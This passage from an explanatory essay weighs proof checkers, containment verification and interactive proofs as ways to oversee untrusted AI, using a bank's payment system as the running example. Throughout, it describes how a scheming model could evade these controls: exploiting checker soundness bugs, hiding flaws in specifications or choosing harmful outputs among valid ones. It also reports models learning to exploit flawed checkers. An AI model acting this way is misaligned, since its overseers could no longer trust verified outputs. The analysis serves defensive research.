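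Alice finally proposes an AI that outputs only proofs of theorems that people chose in advance. The proofs use the axioms of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard foundation for mathematics. A verifier reads the proof and outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't, and people then destroy the verifier. Bob agrees that this might work.

The AI can't get a 1 for a false statement, so it can only choose whether to supply a proof. A 0 means very little, because the statement may be false or too hard to prove, or the AI may have withheld a proof. People never see the proof, so the AI can't use it to persuade them.

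Bob complains that the system is now useless. When Alice suggests asking it about the Riemann Hypothesis, he asks how that would save the world. In his field, researchers rarely know which theorem they need, because most of the work is thinking of the right one. He estimates that such a machine would have put the field only a week or a month ahead. The AI would be more useful if it could suggest theorems, but that would give it a new way to influence people.

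Someone has now proved the Riemann Hypothesis with AI, but Bob's objection is still a good one. The bank is better placed than Bob because it knows which theorem it wants, but it also needs the payment function itself, not just a 1 or a 0. If the code is 10 kilobytes, the model chooses about 80,000 bits, and the proof restricts only what the specification mentions. The model could, for instance, write a function that refuses some authorised payments.

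The bank can remove much of this freedom by asking for a stronger theorem:

∀x ∀r: F(x, r) = approve ↔ A(x, r)

The function must now approve every authorised request and refuse all others. This determines its answer to every request, so the model can influence only what the theorem doesn't cover, such as how long the function takes to run.

### Guarantees for AI systems

A proof about the payment function only has to describe code and records. A proof that an AI system won't harm anyone also has to describe the world it acts in. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that comes from three components:

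- A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The guarantee can be a proof or something weaker, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and to be conservative where possible.

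Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify enough confidence, because testers may miss serious failures. They compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Unlike a bridge, however, a scheming model might look for errors in the engineers' equations. A more capable system may also affect the world in ways its overseers didn't model, in which case the proof would still be valid for the world model, but the world model would no longer match reality.

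Containment verification proves a property of the boundary around the AI, so it doesn't require modeling most of the world. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) apply it to agent frameworks, the software that turns a model's outputs into actions such as reading a file. They assume that the model can choose any action the framework's interface allows, in any order, and prove that the framework blocks every action that breaks a given policy.

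They first write a simplified model of the framework and prove that each of its steps obeys the policy, whatever action the AI chooses. They then prove that every step of a detailed model of the real framework matches a step of the simplified one. If the two also match at the start, every run obeys the policy. The AI appears in the proof only as an arbitrary sequence of actions, so the proof holds however capable the AI is.

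Moon and Varshney demonstrated this on PocketFlow, a minimal framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that an agent could read files only within a chosen folder, use only approved tools and take only a limited number of steps. Claude models wrote the specifications and proofs. In one comparison, a model with access to the code left an important field in the specification empty, so the safety property held only because it applied to nothing. The proof still passed all three of the researchers' quality checks.

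The bank could use this method to strengthen AI control. If an AI agent handles payments, the bank can cap how much the agent can spend without a second approval, and prove that no sequence of actions through the interface exceeds the cap. That would limit the harm even if the monitor missed everything. But the guarantee fails if the agent can reach the payment system by another route, and it is nearly useless if the interface allows something as general as running any command. The guarantee also doesn't cover the content of the agent's writing, such as whether its advice is honest.

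*Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks an untrusted model's plans. The model proposes a sequence of actions, such as a schedule for charging a battery. A trusted verifier simulates them and stops at the first one that would break a hard constraint. The system carries out the longest stretch that is both safe and cheap enough, and calls a slower trusted solver if there isn't one.

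When a 12-billion-parameter model controlled the battery directly, it broke constraints in 98% of runs. With the verifier in place, no proposal source caused any violations, not even an adversary that knew exactly how the verifier worked and replanned at every step to cause as many as possible. The verifier blocked all of the adversary's plans, so the system called the trusted solver every time and lost its speed advantage. In the larger task of deciding which power stations to run, an 8-billion-parameter model made the system almost three times as fast, at 2.1% extra cost.

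Zhou and colleagues conclude that a more capable model makes the system faster without changing its guarantees. Their language models were small, but the safety argument holds for models of any size, provided the simulation is accurate and a trusted solver can always find a safe action. The solver could have done the whole job alone, so the AI mainly saves time. For work that no trusted system can do, such as writing the payment function, the only fallback may be to reject the output.

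### What people still have to trust

The soundness argument assumes that the checker implements the rules correctly. But the checker is software that depends on a compiler, an operating system and hardware. A flaw in any of these could let a false proof through.

Philipp tried to make this list as short as possible. He built a system in which AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all the code and proofs for a set of proof checkers. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the code or proofs. For most proof formats, separate agents wrote two checkers and used different tools to prove each one correct, so a false proof would have to pass both.

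The new checkers rejected all five false proofs in Philipp's red-team test, but the tools around them did worse. Before the fixes, those tools let through some changes to specifications that agents weren't supposed to edit. They also accepted all seven sham tests, which an AI agent had devised for the exercise and which tested nothing. The agents' own validator reported full success before each of six independent reviews of one component, but four of those reviews found serious errors.

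During the project, Philipp also found flaws in three proof checkers and five solvers. His own system still relies on a small proof-checking core, several compilers, the programs that read its input, and human review of specifications. He doesn't consider attacks on the hardware or operating system.

Lean has also had flaws in its kernel, the small core that checks each step. In July 2026, its developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), the flaw could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but it didn't affect the procedure the developers recommend for untrusted proofs.

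Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. The kernel accepted it because of another flaw. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that they issued a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the flaw.

In ordinary logic, any statement follows from a contradiction, so if a flaw in the checker lets a prover derive a contradiction, every false claim becomes provable. A single flaw can therefore remove all of the checker's protection against a prover that can exploit it, whereas a monitor that gets slightly worse misses only slightly more.

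A more capable prover is more likely to find a flaw in the trusted components that would let a false proof through. If q is the probability that such a flaw exists, and s is the probability that the untrusted model finds it if it exists, the model can get a false proof accepted with probability q × s. If q is 2%, the risk is 0.1% for a model with a 5% chance of finding the flaw, and 2% for one that is certain to find it. Greater capability raises s, but s can't exceed 1, so the risk never exceeds q.

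This is the main advantage of proof-gating over monitoring as the gap widens. A model can't exploit a flaw that doesn't exist, and people can reduce q by making the checker simpler or testing it more thoroughly. A monitor can also miss things because it can't understand them, and fixing bugs won't solve that.

Strong models can also help reduce q. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* (2026) lists three more soundness problems that developers found through adversarial testing with AI and then fixed. A scheming model might keep quiet about a flaw, so its failure to report one is weak evidence that none exists. But if it reports one, people can confirm the report by checking whether the kernel accepts a proof of something false.

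Using several checkers also helps, though less than it might seem, because one proof can exploit a different bug in each. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that kernels written in different programming languages are unlikely to share a bug. But an independent checker called nanoda also accepted the Collatz disproof, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains that the proof exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda. If a model had an independent 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each of three checkers, it could fool all three with probability 0.1%. At 90% each, the probability would be 73%.

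A better defence is to prove the checkers correct. Mint reports that two of the checkers used on the Riemann Hypothesis have formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The reviewers also ran the checks on an exported copy of the proof that contained no executable code, which protected the checkers from anything malicious in the original files. Less than a year earlier, Rute (2025) had complained in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* that the Lean community had no clear notion of correctness for proofs from adversarial sources.

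Developers also use proof checkers to train models, which creates a different risk. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* argues that if training rewards models for getting proofs past a flawed checker, the models will learn to exploit its flaws. In the discussion that Rute started, Niels Voss recalled a mild example, in which some of the proofs in the paper on DeepSeek-Prover V2, an AI prover from 2025, were false because they exploited a bug in an old version of Lean. A bank could reduce this risk by checking its payment function with at least one checker that the model's developers had never used in training.

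## How much of what people want from AI can be stated formally?

Suppose the payment function comes with a proof that it approves exactly the authorised requests, and several checkers accept the proof. A month later, the bank finds that it has sent £40,000 to a supplier's former accountant. Nobody had taken her off the list of people who may draw on the supplier's account, so her request was authorised under the specification and the function correctly approved it. The theorem would also hold if the function took a week to answer each request, because the specification sets no time limit.

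The bank can easily add a time limit, since the number of steps a program takes is a mathematical fact. It can't add a condition that the list is correct, because that depends on who works for the supplier. It could require two officers to sign every entry and get a proof that the software enforces this, but both officers could still be mistaken.

A proof checker establishes that a proof supports a statement, not that the statement captures what people intended. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, gives the example of the claim that every prime number greater than 2 is odd. Lean accepts a proof of a faithful version, but it also accepts a theorem named "primes_are_odd", which states that every prime number equal to 4 is odd. No prime equals 4, so the theorem is true but empty. Someone who saw only the theorem's name and that Lean had accepted it would think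 the original claim had been verified. The AI-written specification with an empty field, which Moon and Varshney found, had the same defect.

### Mathematics

Mathematical claims are the easiest to state formally because they are already about precisely defined objects. The specification is the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses. Researchers call it autoformalisation when AI translates ordinary mathematical text into a formal language.

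Once someone has supplied a correct formal statement, AI can often find the proof. According to the lecture, by January 2026 one system had solved 668 of the 672 problems in a benchmark based on the Putnam competition. Writing the statements is harder to automate, because no program can check whether they faithfully capture what was meant. Another project, Goedel-Prover, formalised 1.64 million problem statements. Reading them at one minute each would take a person about 14 years of full-time work.

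A formal proof can also differ from the written argument people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Astra returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Lean's acceptance showed that the theorem was true, but not that the researchers' argument for it was valid.

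Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds the derivatives of a solution up to order m using the derivatives of the input up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs the input's derivatives up to order m + 5, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

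This doesn't make the main theorem any less certain, but a mathematician who borrows the lemma from the paper can't rely on Lean's check. The bank would face the same risk if the model explained its code in plain English. The formal proof wouldn't cover the explanation, and a programmer who trusted the explanation when changing the code later could introduce a fault.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text. They rank this task as harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which no program can solve. However, reviewers only have to resolve the ambiguities in the text in front of them, and they can often ask its author what it means.

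Even in mathematics, much of what AI produces still has no formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came out of an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. It also describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow.

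Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. If each family has one main result, people have to check about 216 main results by reading. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A proof checker would have caught a sign error that invalidated a step.

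Lean can't check whether a result is new or important, because nobody has a formal definition of either. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes ten results that OpenAI published in August, each with a Lean proof. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

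### Software with a clear function

A specification for software describes which outputs are acceptable for each input, and may add limits on time and memory. Even a simple specification is easy to get wrong. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

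AI can now do much of the proving, as it did for Philipp's proof checkers and the agent framework PocketFlow. These programs have unusually clear functions, since a proof checker has to reject invalid proofs and an agent framework has to block forbidden actions. Results such as Leanstral's, on messier programs, are more modest. *Neural Theorem Proving for Verification Conditions* (2026) introduces a benchmark for using AI to prove verification conditions, the separate logical claims that a tool derives from a program and its specification. The program is correct if all of these claims hold.

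Mathematicians have an advantage here because they share a large stock of definitions. Mathlib contained 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions as of July 2026, according to the lecture. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro called for a similar database of correct programs, with their specifications and proofs. A bank that needs a definition of "authorised" will probably still have to write its own.

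Some requirements have no obvious formal version. The bank may want a payment screen that customers find easy to understand, but it can't define "easy to understand" in terms of the code. It would have to show the screen to customers to find out whether they understand it.

### Machines in the physical world

For a machine, the specification has to describe the surroundings as well as the software. Suppose a self-driving car must always be able to stop before it reaches an obstacle. At 20 metres a second, it needs about 26 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction between tyres and road is 0.8, and about 51 metres if it is 0.4. Nobody can predict the friction of every stretch of road, but if the car always keeps 51 metres clear ahead, a proof can cover every road where friction is at least 0.4, assuming that the brakes work and the obstacle stays still.

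A conservative world model like this one allows for everything the real world might do within stated limits, so it doesn't have to be exact. But the car then keeps twice the distance it needs on a good road. If ice lowers the friction to 0.1, the car needs about 204 metres, and the proof no longer applies.

So far, engineers have mostly verified the software and left its surroundings to testing. In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Dickson (2024) describes how NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a tool called PropCheck on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The tool showed that the software would not fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions. About half of those missions have failed, so perfect software would lower the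 failure rate only to about 40%. He also points out that no self-driving car comes with a formal guarantee that it won't crash.

### Advice, research and persuasion

Suppose a bank's AI advises a customer on a mortgage. A specification could require that the interest calculation be correct and that the loan meet the bank's lending rules. To require that the loan be good for the customer, it would need a definition of "good" and a model of her income, health and plans over the next 25 years.

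A model can prove the mathematical steps in a research paper and show that a program computed the statistics correctly. But it can't formally prove that the experiment was worth doing, that the sample was representative, or that the author didn't leave out an inconvenient result.

Persuasion may be the hardest case, because a text can mislead even when every sentence in it meets the specification. A model required to write only true sentences could still choose which truths to mention. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph shown out of context. He adds that developers can't know whether a chatbot's answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, so they don't know whose minds they would need to model.

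### The dispute over what can be verified

Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, considered machine-checkable proofs as a way to use an output that a hostile superintelligence might have written. They thought this was unlikely to work, because people know how to formally verify "almost none of the outputs that we might want" from a powerful AI. They also expected any verification mechanism to have vulnerabilities, especially if people ever read the output.

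Dickson argues that the difficulty lies in modelling the world, not in finding proofs. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, scientists would need to simulate a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, over years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds likewise says that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He broadly favours using AI to write verified software but doesn't see it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

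Supporters of formal guarantees reply that safety rarely requires an exact simulation. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition already allows conservative world models and probabilistic limits. Tegmark and Omohundro propose extending verification to probabilistic programs, which represent uncertain knowledge and update it as evidence comes in. A commenter on Dickson's essay objects that he attacks a much broader goal than his opponents set. They had suggested, for instance, a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. That requires a list of forbidden sequences and a proof about the machine, not a simulation of the human body.

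The commenter's distinction is important, but the guarantee covers only what the specification lists. A machine that can't make anything on the list might still make something harmful that nobody has listed, and a more capable model is more likely to know of such a thing. Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the machine they have is the one described in the proof. Software largely avoids this problem, because the bank can check that the running code has the same digital fingerprint as the code the checker accepted. A physical machine has no such fingerprint, so someone has to inspect it.

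Probabilistic guarantees are weaker when the model might be scheming. Suppose a car can stop in time unless friction falls below 0.4, which happens on one ordinary trip in 10,000. But a model that decides when the car sets out could wait until the road is icy. A limit on the probability of harm is reliable only if it holds for every choice the model could make, and frequencies from ordinary use don't show that.

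One of Dickson's arguments has weakened since 2024. He reasoned that safety proofs for real machines would be so valuable that, if they were practical, several would already exist. But proofs used to require a lot of expert labour, and AI has greatly reduced that. His main argument has held up better, because most of the striking results since then have been in finding proofs and few have been in modelling the world.

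Hubinger and colleagues are probably still right about most of what people ask AI for. However, instead of verifying the model's output, an overseer can sometimes use containment verification, which proves limits on the software that carries out the model's actions. People can often state those limits formally, and the case for proofs is strongest here. Containment verification doesn't help when the harm comes from what people do after reading the model's advice.

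### When the model writes the specification

The capability gap matters again if the untrusted model writes the specification as well as the code. Suppose it defines a request as authorised if the credentials are valid and the account holds enough money. A clerk reads the definition and agrees with it. Then two requests for £800 arrive at the same moment on an account that holds £1,000. The function checks both against the same £1,000 balance and approves them. The theorem holds for each request, but the bank has paid out £600 more than the account held.

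The clerk missed this because nothing in the definition's wording is wrong. The definition treats requests one at a time, but a correct specification would have to cover sequences of them. A specification is usually much easier to read than the code and the proof, but noticing what it leaves out can take as much skill as writing it.

Longer specifications also give a reviewer more chances to miss something. Suppose each definition has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the reviewer catches 80% of flaws. Each definition then has a 0.2% chance of containing a flaw that the reviewer misses. The chance of missing at least one flaw is about 2% for a specification with 12 definitions and about 63% for one with 500. These figures assume the flaws are honest mistakes, whereas a scheming model would put its flaw where the reviewer was least likely to look.

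Developers have several ways to help the reviewer. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) uses a second AI agent that hasn't seen the first one's conversation. This agent reads the exact theorem, checks that the proof addresses it without hidden gaps or changes to the statement, and reports a digital fingerprint of the file it approved. This protects against a model swapping the theorem for an easier one, but it doesn't check whether the original theorem was the right one.

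In one project described in the lecture, an AI model translated the Lean code back into ordinary prose so that people could compare it with what they had meant. The bank could give this job to a trusted model, since describing a definition is easier than inventing one. But the clerk would find an accurate description of the flawed definition just as reasonable as the definition itself.

The bank could also have two models write the definition independently, then ask for a proof that the two versions agree. If the versions disagree, a model can look for a request that only one version authorises, and the clerk can say which version is right. The clerk then judges a concrete request rather than an abstract definition, just as when a critic in a debate presents the two £800 requests. The method fails if both models leave out the same thing, by accident or on purpose.

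### Choosing among correct outputs

Even a perfectly understood specification may leave the model a lot of freedom. Suppose the bank asks the model to choose the order in which to process 30 payments, subject to rules about deadlines and balances. There are about 2.7 × 10³² possible orders. If only one in a million satisfies the rules, about 2.7 × 10²⁶ remain, and a proof checker will accept any of them.

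Now suppose that one in a billion of the acceptable orders would do serious harm that the rules don't mention, such as leaving another bank short of cash at a critical moment. A random choice would have a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, but a scheming model would look for a harmful order, and about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ of them exist. Its chance of doing harm depends on whether it can recognise one, which is a matter of capability. The proof guarantees only that the chosen order follows the rules, so it doesn't protect against a harmful choice among the acceptable orders.

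The bank can reduce this freedom by asking for a particular answer, such as the first acceptable order in a fixed numbering. This reduces completeness, because it is easy to prove that one order satisfies the rules but may be very hard to prove that no earlier one does. The bank could instead have a trusted program generate acceptable orders and pick one at random, but then it would no longer need the untrusted model.

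For advice, there is no obvious way to single out one answer. Thousands of letters could describe the mortgage accurately, and some of them would push the customer towards a bad decision. A more capable model would be better at finding those letters, but the checker would not improve.

### Do better models move the limit?

Better models increase both the number of claims that people can check formally and the number that they can't. All ten of OpenAI's August results came with Lean proofs. In October, about 156 of the main results did, on the same assumption of one per family, but the number that someone had to check by reading rose from none to about 216. Later that month, OpenAI announced a proof of part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists,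 who want to be convinced that it is correct, decides what to do with it.

OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study before the October release. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the group recommends formal proofs wherever possible and funding for mathematicians to understand the results. It thinks people still need to understand machine-made arguments and check them collectively.

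Formal statements take much less work to review when people can reuse definitions. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, but reviewers could compare its statement with a definition already in Mathlib. If banks built a shared library of well-tested definitions, each new payment function would need less review. So how much people can state formally probably depends more on how quickly they agree on good definitions than on how much provers improve. Models can draft those definitions, but people still have to decide whether they are the right ones, and for terms like "good advice" they may never agree.

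### Checking reasoning that stays informal

Some benefits of a formal proof may be available without a formal language. Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, describe a system that breaks an ordinary written solution into small steps. One AI model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a list of what is known at each stage. Every change to the list needs a citation, a computation, or a fact stated in the problem to justify it. Separate AI judges then check whether the justification accounts for the whole change.

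This format is meant to expose hidden assumptions. If a solution divides both sides of an equation by x, the list must already state that x isn't zero. A reader could easily miss the absence of that assumption in ordinary prose. If any step fails and the system can't repair it, the system gives no answer.

On 185 expert-level questions, Theoria certified 105 answers, of which 96 (91.4%) matched the answer key. The solver alone was right on 83.8% of all the questions. The error rate among certified answers was about half the solver's overall rate, but Theoria also left 58 of the solver's correct answers uncertified. On a separate set of science questions, it certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where the reasoning was harder to put into the form Theoria requires.

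A simpler method was just as accurate as Theoria. Saldivar and Slivinski asked AI judges to score whole solutions and kept the 105 with the highest scores, of which 97 or 98 were right, depending on the judge. Theoria did better on 95 proofs with planted errors, catching 90, while a judge that read the whole proof caught 79. Most of the difference came from hidden assumptions, where Theoria caught 29 of 32 and the whole-proof judge caught 20. The two methods did equally well on arithmetic errors and misapplied theorems.

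The step-by-step record lets an overseer challenge a single step without following the whole argument. For the mortgage advice, a clerk could check whether a cited lending rule exists and applies to this customer. But the judges are fallible AI models, so Theoria is far less sound than a proof checker. If the first entry in the list misreads the question, the answer can be wrong even when every later step is valid. Saldivar and Slivinski also haven't tested the system against a model trained to fool its judges, the test that matters most for an untrusted model.

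## Can a single untrusted model prove claims that rest on human judgement?

Proof-gating needs only one model, but it doesn't cover claims that depend on what people think. Debate covers those claims, but it needs a critic capable enough to catch the author's lies. An interactive proof might cover them with only one model. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover over several rounds, partly at random, and then accepts or rejects its claim. The untrusted model would be the prover and the bank the verifier. An honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover answers and however much computing power it has.

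### How random questions expose a lie

Suppose a payment request has only two features, a and b, each either 0 or 1. The payment function wrongly approves a request if a is 1 and b is 0. The formula f(a, b) = a(1 − b) equals 1 for that request and 0 for the other three, so adding f over all four requests gives the number of wrong approvals, which is 1. The prover falsely claims the number is 0.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a formula in a alone, with both values of b already added up. The true formula is g(a) = a. But then g(0) + g(1) = 1, which would expose the lie, so the prover sends g(a) = 0 instead.
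2. The verifier picks a random number for a, say 7, and asks for the formula in b that applies when a = 7. Its values at b = 0 and b = 1 should add up to g(7), which is 0 according to the prover. The true formula is 7(1 − b), whose values add up to 7, so the prover has to lie again. It sends h(b) = 0.
3. The verifier picks a random number for b, say 12, and works out f(7, 12) = 7 × (1 − 12) = −77. The prover's formula gives 0, so the verifier rejects the claim.

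The prover would have escaped detection only if the verifier had picked a = 0 or b = 1, where the false formulas agree with the true ones. In general, two different polynomials of degree k agree at most at k points. If the verifier chooses from a large enough range, each lie almost always forces another, until the prover is defending a claim that the verifier can check by itself.

A request with 70 features has about 10²¹ possible versions, but the verifier needs only 70 rounds. If the polynomials have degree at most 100 and the verifier chooses from 10³⁰ numbers, a lying prover goes undetected with probability at most 7 × 10⁻²⁷. The honest prover still has to add up 10²¹ terms, so a formal proof is more practical for this claim.

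Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, IP = PSPACE, shows how much such methods can prove. IP is the class of problems for which a single prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier through an interactive proof. It equals PSPACE, the class that the original debate theorem reaches with two debaters, so a second debater seems unnecessary. In an obfuscated argument, the critic loses because it can't find the flaw, but here the verifier can detect a false value without knowing where to look, because the algebra spreads its effect over almost every point.

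Proving such claims with a single untrusted model would be a big advantage over debate, which assumes that the two models have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) says these assumptions may be unrealistic.

### Human judgement as a black box

The last step of the example works because f is a formula, so the verifier can evaluate it at a = 7 and b = 12 even though no real request has those features. Suppose instead that a payment counts as wrong if a bank clerk would find it suspicious. The clerk can judge any real payment, but not one with a = 7 and b = 12, so the verifier cannot do its final check.

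Theorists call this kind of black box an oracle. Anyone can ask it a question and get an answer, but nobody can see how it works. A result relativises if it still holds when all parties can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Unlike IP = PSPACE, the debate theorem relativises, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one ordinary question and put it to the oracle.

Chen and colleagues cite a claim by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute that an interactive-proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The argument is that safety depends on human judgement, which people can consult but can't write out as a formula. The claim is a rule of thumb that applies only where the verifier relies on people or something equally opaque.

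The bank could avoid the problem by replacing the clerk with a trusted AI model, since a computer can write out every step of that model's calculation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) notes that cryptographers have already built proof systems for the outputs of neural networks, including large language models. But such a proof would establish the trusted model's judgement of a payment, not the clerk's, and a capable untrusted model could look for payments on which the two disagree.

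### Why one prover is not always enough

In 2025, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved that no single-prover method can work efficiently for every computation that consults an oracle. Their proof uses a random oracle, for which knowing some answers reveals nothing about the rest. According to Chiesa and colleagues, the result rules out protocols in which the verifier does much less work than the computation. It applies even if the verifier can question the prover over many rounds and only has to catch cheating provers with limited computing power.

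As a simplified example, suppose a contract has 10,000 clauses and is safe to sign only if a lawyer would approve every one. The lawyer would reject one clause, at a random position. A dishonest prover can follow the honest strategy while pretending that the lawyer would approve that clause too. Its replies then match the ones an honest prover would give about a safe contract, which the verifier has to accept.

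The verifier can discover the difference only by asking the lawyer about the bad clause. If it has time to ask the lawyer 500 questions, it has a 95% chance of missing that clause. Asking the prover cleverer questions doesn't help, because its answers are still consistent with a safe contract.

In a debate, a critic that could predict the lawyer's verdicts would solve this problem by naming the clause.

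### Answers that survive a few wrong judgements

The contract is a hard case because a single judgement decides the answer. Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough when the computation is ε-robust, meaning that its answer stays the same as long as no more than a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose the bank wants to know whether most of last year's 10,000 complaints were justified. A clerk who read them all would uphold 4,900, so the true answer is no. To make the answer yes, a dishonest prover has to misreport at least 101 judgements, which is just over 1%. A simplified version of the protocol works as follows:

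1. The prover writes down a verdict on every complaint and commits to the list, so that it can't change any entry later.
2. It proves that the list leads to the answer it claims. This step needs no new judgements, so the older methods for written-out computations are enough.
3. The verifier picks 500 complaints at random and asks the clerk to judge them. It rejects the claim if any verdict differs from the list.

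If more than 1% of the judgements are false, the chance that all 500 checks miss them is at most 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The clerk reads only 5% of the complaints. The same 500 checks would be enough for a million complaints, as long as the answer would still hold with 1% of the judgements wrong. A more capable prover is no more likely to escape detection, because it has to commit to its list of judgements before the verifier picks which ones to check.

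One published protocol uses 2/ε checks, which would be 200 here. A false list would have about a 13% chance of passing them, so the bank would have to repeat the protocol to become more confident.

Robustness is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. If the clerk's verdict on a complaint determines which follow-up questions the bank asks, one false verdict can change many of them. The definition counts only the answers that the prover falsified, but the final answer has to hold despite all the later changes they cause.

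Spot checks are nearly useless in the legal-contract example, because the prover needs only one false judgement and 500 checks catch it 5% of the time. Chen and colleagues take the example from the work on doubly-efficient debate, although it seems close to the worst case for their own method. Some debate protocols have the same weakness, because they require stable arguments.

They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority view. That would reduce the effect of people's random mistakes, but it wouldn't solve the problem with the contract. If 11 lawyers judge each of the 10,000 clauses, there are 110,000 judgements, and the prover can get a bad clause approved by falsifying six of the 11 judgements about it. A random check then has about a 1 in 18,000 chance of finding a false judgement. The bank would need tens of thousands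 of checks, while asking one lawyer about every clause would take only 10,000.

### Oracles that can do more than a person

The verifier can check fragile conclusions if the oracle has algebraic structure. Suppose the oracle's answers come from a low-degree polynomial, and it can answer at any number the verifier chooses, not just at real cases. The prover then finds a polynomial G that passes through all its questions to the oracle, and another, F, that gives the oracle's answers. It commits to both and proves that these answers lead to its conclusion. The verifier picks a random number u, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u).

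One question to the oracle is enough because a single false answer makes F the wrong polynomial, which differs from the right one almost everywhere. With 10,000 questions and an oracle of degree 20, the two polynomials could agree at no more than about 200,000 of perhaps 10³⁸ points.

Chen and colleagues point out that a standard method turns any database of yes-or-no entries into a suitable polynomial, so the bank could use this protocol for claims about its account records. The bank couldn't use it for the clerk's opinions unless the clerk had already recorded an opinion on every possible question.

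Chiesa and colleagues describe another way to avoid the impossibility result, in which the oracle attaches a cryptographic signature to each answer. The prover collects the signed answers and proves that they lead to its conclusion. The verifier never has to consult the oracle, and it won't accept even one false judgement unless someone forges a signature. The bank has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key private.

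This saves the verifier's time but not the lawyers', who still have to make and sign all 10,000 judgements. It is most useful for judgements that people would make anyway and that many others later rely on, such as laboratory results.

Signatures also help with privacy. Chiesa and colleagues prove that, without signatures, verifying some claims requires exposing the confidential data behind them, even if the verifier has much more time than the original computation took. A second debater doesn't help, because it might reveal the secret if it knows it, and the original problem remains if it doesn't.

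### Does the guarantee hold against any prover?

A protocol has statistical soundness if it rejects false claims with high probability even when the prover has unlimited computing power. Like the guarantee of a correct proof checker, this doesn't weaken as the capability gap widens. Computational soundness covers only provers that run in polynomial time, and it usually depends on the assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard for them.

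Chen and colleagues give protocols of both kinds. The table leaves out constants and small factors. In it, n is the length of the input and D is the depth of the computation, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another.

| Setting | Holds against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust answer, all questions known in advance | Any prover | 1/ε | D |
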